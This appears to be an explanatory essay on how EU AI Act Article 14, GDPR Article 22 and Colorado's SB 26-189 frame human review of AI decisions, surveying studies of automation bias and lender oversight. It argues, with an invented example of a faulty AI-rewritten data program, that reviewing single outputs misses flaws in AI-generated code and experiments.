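# Why human oversight duties written for individual decisions fit AI-generated code and experiments poorly

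## What do the EU and Colorado rules ask a human overseer to do?

Human oversight duties are legal rules requiring that a person be able to check what an AI system produces and, where necessary, set it aside. Three well-known examples are Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which the state's governor signed in May 2026. They deal largely with decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a flat or a loan, although the AI Act also covers AI in machinery, medical devices and other products. AI systems now also write software, run experiments and help design other AI systems, and flaws in that work can stay hidden until long after somebody has approved it. If such flaws are common, an overseer who reviews and overrides single outputs will miss much of what goes wrong. Estimating how much takes evidence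 about code and research, as well as an understanding of what these laws require.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank runs her application through a credit-scoring system bought from a software company. The system gives her a score of 540, which a loan officer sees alongside the bank's cut-off of 600 and a recommendation to refuse. The officer opens the file, notices that the system counted eleven months of parental leave as unemployment, and approves the loan.

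Reading the file and checking whether the score fits it is review. Approving the loan against the recommendation is an override, which means disregarding, changing or reversing an AI output. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it developed and supplied the system, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the system. A bank that built its own scoring system would be both. The Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness, but not detecting fraud, as a high-risk use, so its strictest requirements apply to the system.

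A rule that the officer must be able to look at this score and override it is a decision-level duty, because it applies to one output about one applicant. Lawmakers could also impose process-level duties, which would apply in the same way whether or not this woman had ever asked for a loan. For example, they could require the software company to test the system on past applicants before selling it and keep a record of every version, and require the bank to compare refusal rates between groups each quarter.

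Neither kind of duty can replace the other. The officer caught the parental-leave mistake because the evidence was in the file. But suppose the system takes twelve points off everyone who works part-time, for no good reason. This changes the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off, and no single file looks wrong, so only someone who compares many files will find the error. A system can also pass every test before release and still misread one woman's payslips, and a quarterly comparison of refusal rates will not correct the decision on her loan.

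### Article 14: oversight while the system is in use

Article 14 is mainly a duty on providers. Its first paragraph requires them to design and develop high-risk systems, including the interface the overseer uses, so that people can effectively oversee the systems "during the period in which they are in use" (European Commission, *Article 14*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026). A provider can therefore breach the paragraph before any bank has used its system to score an applicant, although the oversight itself begins only once the system is in use. The article does not define "effectively".

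Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when deployers use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. This matters especially where risks persist despite the other requirements in the same section of the Act, which are mostly process-level duties such as risk management and record-keeping. The human overseer is therefore a backstop to other safeguards, and it would be unfair to judge Article 14 as if it were the EU's whole answer to a faulty system.

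Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the loan case, a built-in measure might be a screen that withholds the recommendation until the officer has opened the file. A measure for the deployer might be an instruction that a second officer should look at every refusal within twenty points of the cut-off.

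The core of the article is paragraph 4. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system puts out;
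- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Points (c) and (d) are clearly decision-level duties, since they concern a person's ability to understand a single output and reject it. Points (a) and (e) are broader. Someone who monitors a scoring system for unexpected performance may well look at a month of scores together, and someone who presses the stop button halts all scoring. The common description of Article 14 as a right to veto single outputs is therefore too narrow. A conscientious bank could use point (a) to look for a part-time penalty that no single file reveals, but paragraph 4 does not require it to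 examine scores together. The overseer's duties also concern a running system, while other articles cover how it is built and tested.

Point (b) is an odd thing to require of a provider. A provider can supply a warning, a training module or an interface that makes blind agreement harder, but it can't control whether the overseer is aware. Experiments are needed to show whether awareness improves decisions.

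Paragraph 4 requires that overseers be *able* to do these things. It does not require anyone to examine every output or to disagree at some minimum rate. If a loan officer accepts every recommendation for a year, that alone does not put the provider in breach. The recommendations may all have been right, or the officer may have stopped reading the files. Paragraph 4 does not distinguish these cases as long as the system's design left the officer able to intervene.

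Paragraph 5 is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requires a human check for each identification that leads to action. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That exception is wide, because police and border agencies are among the most obvious users of such systems.

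### Who the overseer is, and when the duty starts

Article 14 concerns what the system makes possible, while Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The bank in the example could not meet this requirement by assigning a trainee who has no power to approve a loan that the system has marked for refusal. Beyond that, the bank is largely free to organise its staff as it chooses.

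The two provisions create duties for the software company and the bank, but they do not entitle the applicant to demand that somebody look at her case again. Article 86 of the AI Act gives her a right to a clear explanation of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. She has to turn to data protection law to have the decision itself reviewed.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include Article 14 on human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the part of the EU's "Digital Omnibus" simplification package that deals with the AI Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, gave its final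 approval at the end of June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the new deadlines have been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14. No authority has yet been able to enforce the article, so any verdict on how it works in practice is a forecast.

### Article 22 of the GDPR: when nobody took part

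Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions in which no human had a real part, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act presupposes an overseer. Article 22's first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

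There are three exceptions. A controller (the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, here the bank) may leave the decision to a machine:

- where this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- where EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- where the person has explicitly consented.

If the bank relies on contract or consent, it must provide its own safeguards. At a minimum, the GDPR requires the bank to let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data.

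A person therefore becomes involved only after the decision, and only if the applicant asks. Unlike Article 14(4), with its five points, Article 22 does not list what that person must know or be able to do. It also does not require anyone to check the scores of applicants who did not complain.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the example a loan officer made the decision, so on a simple reading the article does not apply and the applicant has no right to human intervention. A bank could then avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm". The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines that they finished in 2018. Under these, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

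The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies when a person makes the final decision but mostly follows the score. For the loan officer in the example, whether it applies would depend on how often she departs from the recommendation, and on what grounds.

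Lawyers have also argued over whether paragraph 1 is a right that people must invoke or a ban that binds the controller from the start. If it is a right, the bank may automate its refusals until somebody objects, whereas a ban means the bank needs one of the three exceptions before it automates any. The Court treated paragraph 1 as a ban in the SCHUFA case, and AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes current law as a general ban with listed exceptions.

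### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in another part of the Digital Omnibus, to amend Article 22 of the GDPR. It wanted to recast the rule as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted to settle a dispute about the contract exception. Because a bank's loan officers could decide on a loan themselves, one can argue that automation is never strictly "necessary" for a loan contract. The Commission answers in the proposal's preamble that the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it. Where several automated methods would work equally well, the preamble says the controller should choose the less intrusive one. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reprints the preamble with the Council's edits.

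The Commission presented this as a way to provide legal certainty. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the text shifts Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa made much the same complaint. The dispute was about when a bank may decide without a human. The Commission left Article 22's third paragraph unchanged, so an applicant refused by a machine could still request human intervention afterwards.

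The member states were unenthusiastic at first, and the Council's draft of 20 February 2026 appeared to drop the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the structure of Article 22 among the core elements of the GDPR that the draft seemed to leave intact, and welcomes this. Part of the change returned in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate of 22 June. Its preamble again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which is closer to the existing law than the Commission's version was. But it also contains the clarification about contracts, so a bank could automate its refusals even where a human could have decided. The member states seem to have compromised by keeping the description of Article 22 as a right while accepting the Commission's reading of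 the article's most useful exception.

Agreement took another four months. Germany and seven other states asked for more time, and the item came off the Council's agenda at the end of June, according to the Czech association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* page. Ambassadors discussed a new version on 7 October without adopting it and agreed on a mandate on 21 October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate.

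The treatment of Article 22 in that mandate, document 14756/26, drew little attention. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the main GDPR changes in the mandate but does not mention Article 22. The late changes that Rijo reports concern trade secrets and a Commission report on burdens for small companies, which suggests that the June wording on Article 22 may well have carried over.

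The mandate is only an opening position for talks, which can start once the European Parliament has adopted its own. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Parliament appears to be leaning towards keeping protections. A joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Article 22 keeps its original wording until the institutions agree.

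### Colorado: from governing systems to reviewing decisions

Colorado's legislature first wrote a law with duties covering both individual decisions and the process behind them, then removed most of the process-level duties. Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act of 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers of high-risk systems would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial modification, and check every year that the system was not discriminating. People who received an adverse decision could appeal it.

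The legislature postponed the start of these duties to 30 June 2026, then voted to replace the act before that date. The replacement passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page, it repeals the 2024 provisions and re-enacts them with new requirements. The new act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

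The new law covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, for use in a decision about an individual. Its duties bite when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. That takes two things under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026): the output was more than a trivial factor, and it affected the outcome. The decision must also fall in one of seven fields:

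- education
- employment
- housing
- financial or lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and benefits

The test is considerably wider than "solely automated". The law still applies to a loan officer who weighs the score along with other evidence, even one who often disagrees with it.

Colorado's law requires the bank to give the applicant clear notice before using the system on her application, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the bank refuses her, it has thirty days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and to explain her rights. A lender that already sends the notices required by federal credit law can rely on them if they also contain what Colorado requires. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong data about her and request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration.

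Here the legislature was more exact than the EU's. The reviewer must be someone whom the deployer has designated and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. Four conditions come on top of that. The reviewer:

- (a) considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- (b) has training in conducting such reviews;
- (c) does not default to the system's output;
- (d) has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it.

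Condition (a) requires the reviewer to check the payslips, since a reviewer who only re-reads the score would learn nothing new. Condition (c) goes furthest, because a Colorado reviewer who gives in to automation bias has not carried out a meaningful review, whereas under the AI Act the overseer should be *in a position* to remain aware of that bias. Condition (c) will be hard to enforce, because a reviewer who confirms a refusal after honest thought and one who confirms it out of habit leave the same result in the file, unless the deployer also records the reasons. Condition (d) is limited because the developer need not disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets, so the reviewer judges the output without any right to inspect what produced it.

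The provision that grants the right to human review also contains a larger limit. The deployer must give the applicant an opportunity for review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. A bank that refuses forty loans a month could hardly argue that review costs too much, but an employer whose software rejects 200,000 applicants a year might try. The excuse will be easiest to make where automation has gone furthest. The legislature's summary of the act lists the right to human review but omits this limit.

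Colorado's rules also require review only when a decision goes against a person and that person requests it. Nobody has to re-examine a loan that the system wrongly recommended, or a refusal that the applicant didn't ask to have reviewed.

Set side by side, the two Colorado acts differ like this:

| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-management programme | Required of deployers | Gone |
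| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after substantial modifications | Gone |
| Yearly check for discrimination | Required of deployers | Gone |
| Human review of an adverse decision | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required | Required, in a shorter form |
| Records | Impact assessments and related records, for three years | Records that show compliance, for three years |

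The 2026 act keeps some process-level duties. Developers must still describe a system's known limitations and notify deployers of material updates, and both must keep records. But the act no longer requires anyone to examine the system as a whole and check whether it treats people badly. A yearly impact assessment is meant to find problems like the part-time penalty in the loan example. Under the 2026 act, the penalty would come to light if enough refused applicants asked for review and a reviewer noticed the pattern, or if somebody sued under the state's existing anti-discrimination law. The act leaves that law in place, and courts are to divide fault under it between developer and deployer.

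The act itself gives individuals no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce its duties on disclosure, records and review. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company sixty days to correct a violation, if a cure seems possible and the company has not violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general must also adopt rules on the right to human review by 1 January 2027, the day the act begins to apply, after public notice, written comments and at least one hearing. Those rules are the most likely source of guidance on what "commercially reasonable" means and how a deployer could prove that its reviewers do not simply default to the score.

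## When does reviewing individual decisions work?

A loan officer can have all the authority, training and information that Article 14 or Colorado's law calls for and still prevent no harm, because the flaw may lie somewhere that a review of one decision never reaches. Review and override prevent harm when four conditions hold:

1. There is a distinct output to review, such as a score, a recommendation or a refusal.
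2. The reviewer can see the flaw with the evidence at hand.
3. The review comes before the harm, or soon after it.
4. Overriding the output repairs the harm.

No statute sets out these conditions as a list, but a right to human review is worth little without them.

### How a refused loan can meet all four

When the scoring system counted an applicant's parental leave as unemployment, it produced one score and one recommendation, so the loan officer knows what to review. The applicant's file shows that she was on leave from a job during the eleven months in question. The officer opens the file before the bank replies to her, so she has lost nothing yet, and approving the application gives her the loan that the mistake would have denied her.

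Lending also suits human review because models handle some facts about applicants' lives badly. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework for matching oversight to risk, uses the term *human in command* for an arrangement in which a loan officer makes the final decision and can consider a recent job change or temporary hardship. HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, likewise concludes in a case study of consumer lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

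Small changes to the story can break a condition. Suppose she wanted the loan to buy a flat, and the bank reviews its refusal six weeks later. By then the seller may have found another buyer, so an override would get her the loan too late to buy the flat. The hidden penalty for part-time work breaks another condition, because the officer can't see it in her file.

Meeting all four conditions makes it possible for a reviewer to prevent harm but doesn't guarantee it. The officer may not open the file, may trust the score even when the file contradicts it, or may override a correct score. Researchers have measured how often these failures happen, mostly in lending, hiring and criminal justice, where each decision concerns one person. Their results therefore come from settings well suited to review.

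### The case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term precisely.

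Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. In experiments, participants discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

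Green reports two findings that bear directly on current laws. Automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. This is a problem for Article 14(4)(b), which relies on awareness. Explanations of an algorithm's output also failed to help people use the algorithm better, and sometimes led them to trust wrong recommendations more.

Colorado's legislature has since addressed one of Green's complaints by spelling out what a meaningful review involves. But its conditions closely resemble three that Green had found in earlier guidance and doubted: power to override the system, understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant evidence. Green objected that officials often already have the power to override and use it badly, and that the other two conditions are very hard to meet.

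Green also argues that oversight rules themselves do harm, because they make a bad system look safe and shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false face match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. Green thinks an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Policymakers have largely taken the opposite approach. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in recent American rules for AI in government.

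The survey gives strong reason not to assume that review works, but it is weaker evidence that review can't work. Much of the research came from laboratory experiments and American courts, and Green mentions an exception in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Several larger studies of professionals have appeared since.

### Too much trust, or too little

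Automation bias is much older than current AI. Psychologists documented it in aviation, and they mostly treat it as a problem of attention, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain. Tiredness, workload, a confusing interface or a lack of personal accountability can all make it worse. It can be a large problem among experts too. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. (That is a share of the errors. It does not mean that the clinicians got 45.5% of the scans wrong.)

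A better system may make the problem worse, because when a recommendation is nearly always right, checking it carefully is nearly always wasted effort, and a sensible person will check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model of this trade-off and tested it by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. The more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, and with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. Reviewers seem to check less carefully as errors become rarer and harder to spot.

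But professionals do not simply obey the AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on this, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public, who served as the "applicants", added up numbers against the clock and played a game that measured whether they would repay money entrusted to them. The researchers then showed 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany twelve pairs of applicants each. In each pair, the professional chose whom to hire or lend to, and their payment depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

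The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told users which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the grade the system gave for each characteristic, including gender.

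Participants followed the two systems' advice at the same low rate. Even when a system's grades for two applicants were two points apart, participants chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

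Yet the discriminatory advice still affected the results. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and the generic system led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. So a low rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are filtering out a system's bias. They may reject much of its advice for their own reasons and absorb the bias from the rest.

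The experiment shows that professionals did not correct a bias the researchers had pointed out to them. It didn't test how well they would catch a factual mistake in a file, because participants saw six characteristics and some grades, and had no payslips or references to check. In interviews afterwards, some participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and said they never learn whether their decisions were right.

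Evidence from other fields is also mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment in selective college admissions, where showing reviewers a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites work showing that some judges outperform the algorithm, so an average over all judges does not show whose overrides are worth having.

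### What this means for Article 14

Article 14 names only automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this could push providers towards interfaces that make reviewers doubt every output and reject correct ones. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that this worry is realistic. If a bank trained its officers to distrust the score, their own prejudices might influence its decisions more.

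Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch in who carries the duty. The awareness duty falls on the software company, but the bank decides how many files an officer handles in a day, how much training the officer receives and whether anyone reviews the officer's decisions. They think Article 26 can plausibly cover the bank's share, although it does not mention automation bias.

Proof is harder still, because one wrong decision rarely shows whether automation bias was the cause. An expert would need a run of decisions, perhaps with time stamps showing that an officer approved forty recommendations in ten minutes. The right answer is also often unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% threshold, but a reviewer could reasonably call the process fair.

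A bank that satisfies Article 14 may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier read the SCHUFA ruling to mean that even a well-trained officer who is fully aware of automation bias can be part of an automated decision.

### Where review has helped

Several field studies of lending found that people improved on an algorithm's decisions. In *The Power of Disagreement*, evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together, with limited or rich information and with or without the algorithm's rationale. Their joint decisions were better than those of either alone.

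Tian Lu, who worked on the experiment, explained the gain in an interview (Arizona State University, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). The algorithm was already very accurate, and the improvement came from a few cases where an evaluator noticed that the algorithm's reasons did not fit together. Showing evaluators the rationale barely changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but they chose better cases to disagree on. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too much made the decisions worse.

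This seems to conflict with Green's finding that explanations don't help. A plausible way to reconcile the two is that an explanation helps when it exposes a contradiction the reviewer can check, and does harm when it merely sounds convincing. This fits the earlier condition that flaws must be visible, because the evaluators did well where the evidence in front of them revealed the error.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and a colleague who handled the application, and makes the final decision. The 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan. Chen and colleagues estimate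 that the system's own recommendations would have earned an average of 12,109 yuan, so the officers added about 9%.

Despite this average, the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. Officers did better when their notes contained information the system lacked, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments. They did worse when they came from the same town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were probably tired, such as during peak hours.

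These results need some care because the officers lent more than the system recommended, and the difference in loan size accounted for most of the difference in profit. The company also isn't allowed to keep data on rejected applications, so the study can't show how many good borrowers both the system and the officers turned away. Profit is the lender's measure of success, and applicants may measure it differently.

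Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised study of 428 lenders that extended trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They gave some of the lenders more room to depart from a machine's credit model. Chen and colleagues report that more discretion was associated with a larger fall in credit risk.

Hiring offers one clearly favourable result on fairness. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters could look at a recommender system's list of candidates before searching a CV database, or skip the list. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the system's, and recruiters who first worked through the system's list and then searched for themselves produced the fairest lists. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations,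 often according to how hard the job looked, so the kind of job may explain part of the difference. The portal also hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, a safeguard many employers lack.

By contrast, an older study of 15 service-sector firms found that managers who more often made exceptions to the results of a job test ended up with worse hires on average, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment.

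Together, the studies suggest that review can improve decisions about people, sometimes noticeably, when reviewers have information of their own, enough time and a reason to choose their disagreements carefully. The power to override decisions doesn't by itself guarantee these conditions or better decisions. Nearly all of the studies measure whether decisions improved, not whether reviewers who corrected a decision also found out what had caused the mistake. That becomes important when the cause is software that keeps running.

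### A lender with a flaw in its code

In this invented example, a lender uses a program to turn application forms into the table of figures that its scoring system reads. The lender asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software over many steps with little human input, to rewrite this program. The old code marked a missing job history as "unknown". The new code enters a zero, so the scoring system, which has not changed, treats the applicant as someone who has never had a job.

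The lender receives 10,000 applications a month, and 400 of them lack a job history. The zero doesn't change the outcome for 360 of these, but the lender wrongly refuses the other 40.

Suppose that 5% of the 40 ask for a human review, or two people a month. The 5% is a guess, but there are good reasons to expect a low rate. Green notes that review on request puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and that many of them lack the knowledge or means to request one. A refused applicant has no way of knowing that there is a zero where her job history should be.

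The reviewer opens one of the two files, finds payslips from the past three years, sees that the zero must be wrong, and approves the loan. All four conditions hold for this applicant, and the review succeeds.

Finding the flaw in the code takes more. The reviewer has to wonder where the zero came from, suspect the software rather than a typing mistake or a skipped question, and persuade an engineer to look. Suppose that each review has a 5% chance of leading to the code. The chance that neither of the month's two reviews does so is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The monthly chance of discovery is therefore

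1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

After *n* months there have been 2*n* reviews, and the chance that at least one has led to the flaw in the code is 1 − 0.95²ⁿ. This chance is 46% after six months and 51% after seven. After seven months, the lender will have wrongly refused about 280 people, only 14 of whom will have had a review. There is a 29% chance that the flaw survives a whole year, in which case the lender will have wrongly refused 480 people.

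The result depends heavily on the two guesses:

| Share of the 40 who get a review | Chance that one review leads to the code | Monthly chance of discovery | Discovery more likely than not in | Wrongful refusals by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 9.75% | month 7 | 280 |
| 20% | 5% | 33.7% | month 2 | 80 |
| 5% | 1% | 2.0% | month 35 | 1,400 |
| 100% | 5% | 87.1% | month 1 | 40 |

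The last row partly supports reviewing every refusal. But the lender does not know which 40 refusals are wrong, so its officers would have to review all the others too. With that workload, the chance that an officer questions one odd zero would probably fall well below 5%.

The calculation also treats the reviews as independent. If one officer handles all of them, that officer may become suspicious at the third or fourth strange zero and discover the problem sooner. If the lender spreads the reviews over a dozen officers, each sees only one zero and has little reason to suspect the software.

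Whatever numbers one assumes, an override changes the decision on one application and leaves the code as it was. The program still enters a zero for the next applicant without a job history, however careful the officer was. If both reviews in a month end in approval, 38 people still go without a loan they should have had. The lender could find the pattern in its aggregate data, but an officer reviewing a single file does not see those data.

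Something similar happened at Wells Fargo, with software that predates coding agents. From March 2010 to April 2018, an underwriting tool overstated attorneys' fees, which led the bank to turn down 870 homeowners who should have qualified for a loan modification or repayment plan, according to Fortune (2018). This averages about nine wrongful refusals a month. The Real Deal's *Wells Fargo software error led to hundreds of home foreclosures* (2018) reports that the bank identified the errors after it expanded an internal review. By then it had foreclosed on about 545 of the homeowners, and reversing the refusals could not by itself give them back their homes.

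## Do these duties reach AI-written code and experiments?

The reviewer at the hypothetical lender corrected one refusal but left a faulty program running. Whether the law required anyone to check the program depends on what triggers each duty. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to a high-risk system in use, Article 22 of the GDPR to a decision about a person, and Colorado's SB 26-189 to technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. The lender's scoring system falls under Article 14 and SB 26-189, and also under Article 22 if the loan officers mostly follow its scores. The coding agent that rewrote the program generally falls under none of the three.

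### A high-risk product from an ordinary tool

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, so two agents that run on the same model can face different rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI agents into nine kinds and lists the rules that apply to each. An agent that assesses creditworthiness is high-risk. For a coding agent, the paper lists only Article 50 of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 50 deals with transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's security law for software and connected devices, and it matters if the code goes into such a product.

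So Article 14 requires oversight measures for the lender's scoring system but not for the agent whose code feeds it. Similarly, a medical device may be high-risk even though the agent that wrote its software is not.

A coding agent can become high-risk if its purpose changes. If the lender told the agent to judge applicants itself, Article 25 would make the lender the provider of a high-risk system. Companies that sell general-purpose agents can't always foresee such uses. Nannini and colleagues suggest that these companies either prohibit use in fields such as credit and hiring, by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply.

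The distinction is also less clear when the agent is part of the product. Suppose a system writes a short program for each loan application, runs it on the applicant's bank statements and turns the result into a score. Writing the code is then a step in the scoring, so Article 14 covers it too.

It is less clear whether the program in the example, which turns application forms into figures, is part of the scoring system. The lender maintains the program, so the company that sold the scoring system and owes most of the Article 14 duties may never have seen it. The closest rule for the lender is Article 26(4), which requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Filling a column with false zeros arguably breaches that rule, but the duty applies to the process that produces the data, so a loan officer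 cannot fulfil it by reviewing an individual file.

### Experiments and the research exclusions

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system before it goes on the market or into service.

Suppose the lender has an agent train 200 candidate scoring models over a weekend and keep the best one. Article 14 applies to the chosen model once the lender puts it into service, not to the training runs. From then on, loan officers can override the model's scores, but the article gives them no part in judging how the agent picked it. If the agent compared the models on flawed test data, the officers would see only the chosen model's scores.

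Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the words "specifically" and "sole" limit the first exclusion to systems built for scientific research and used for nothing else. The Act's preamble treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research but defines neither. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction and counts research as scientific only if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate fault to study the fault would be scientific, while finding ways to use computer chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits, since scientific research can be large in scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider. It is also an open question whether the Act covers systems that an AI company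 uses only internally.

This debate has limited bearing on Article 14, because a system outside the exclusions must still be high-risk before the article applies, and running experiments in chemistry or machine learning is not in itself a high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues place research agents, by which they mostly mean agents that search and summarise documents, at lower risk unless their work feeds into high-risk decisions. A court could therefore read both exclusions as narrowly as Pistillo does and still find that Article 14 did not require human oversight of an AI-run experiment.

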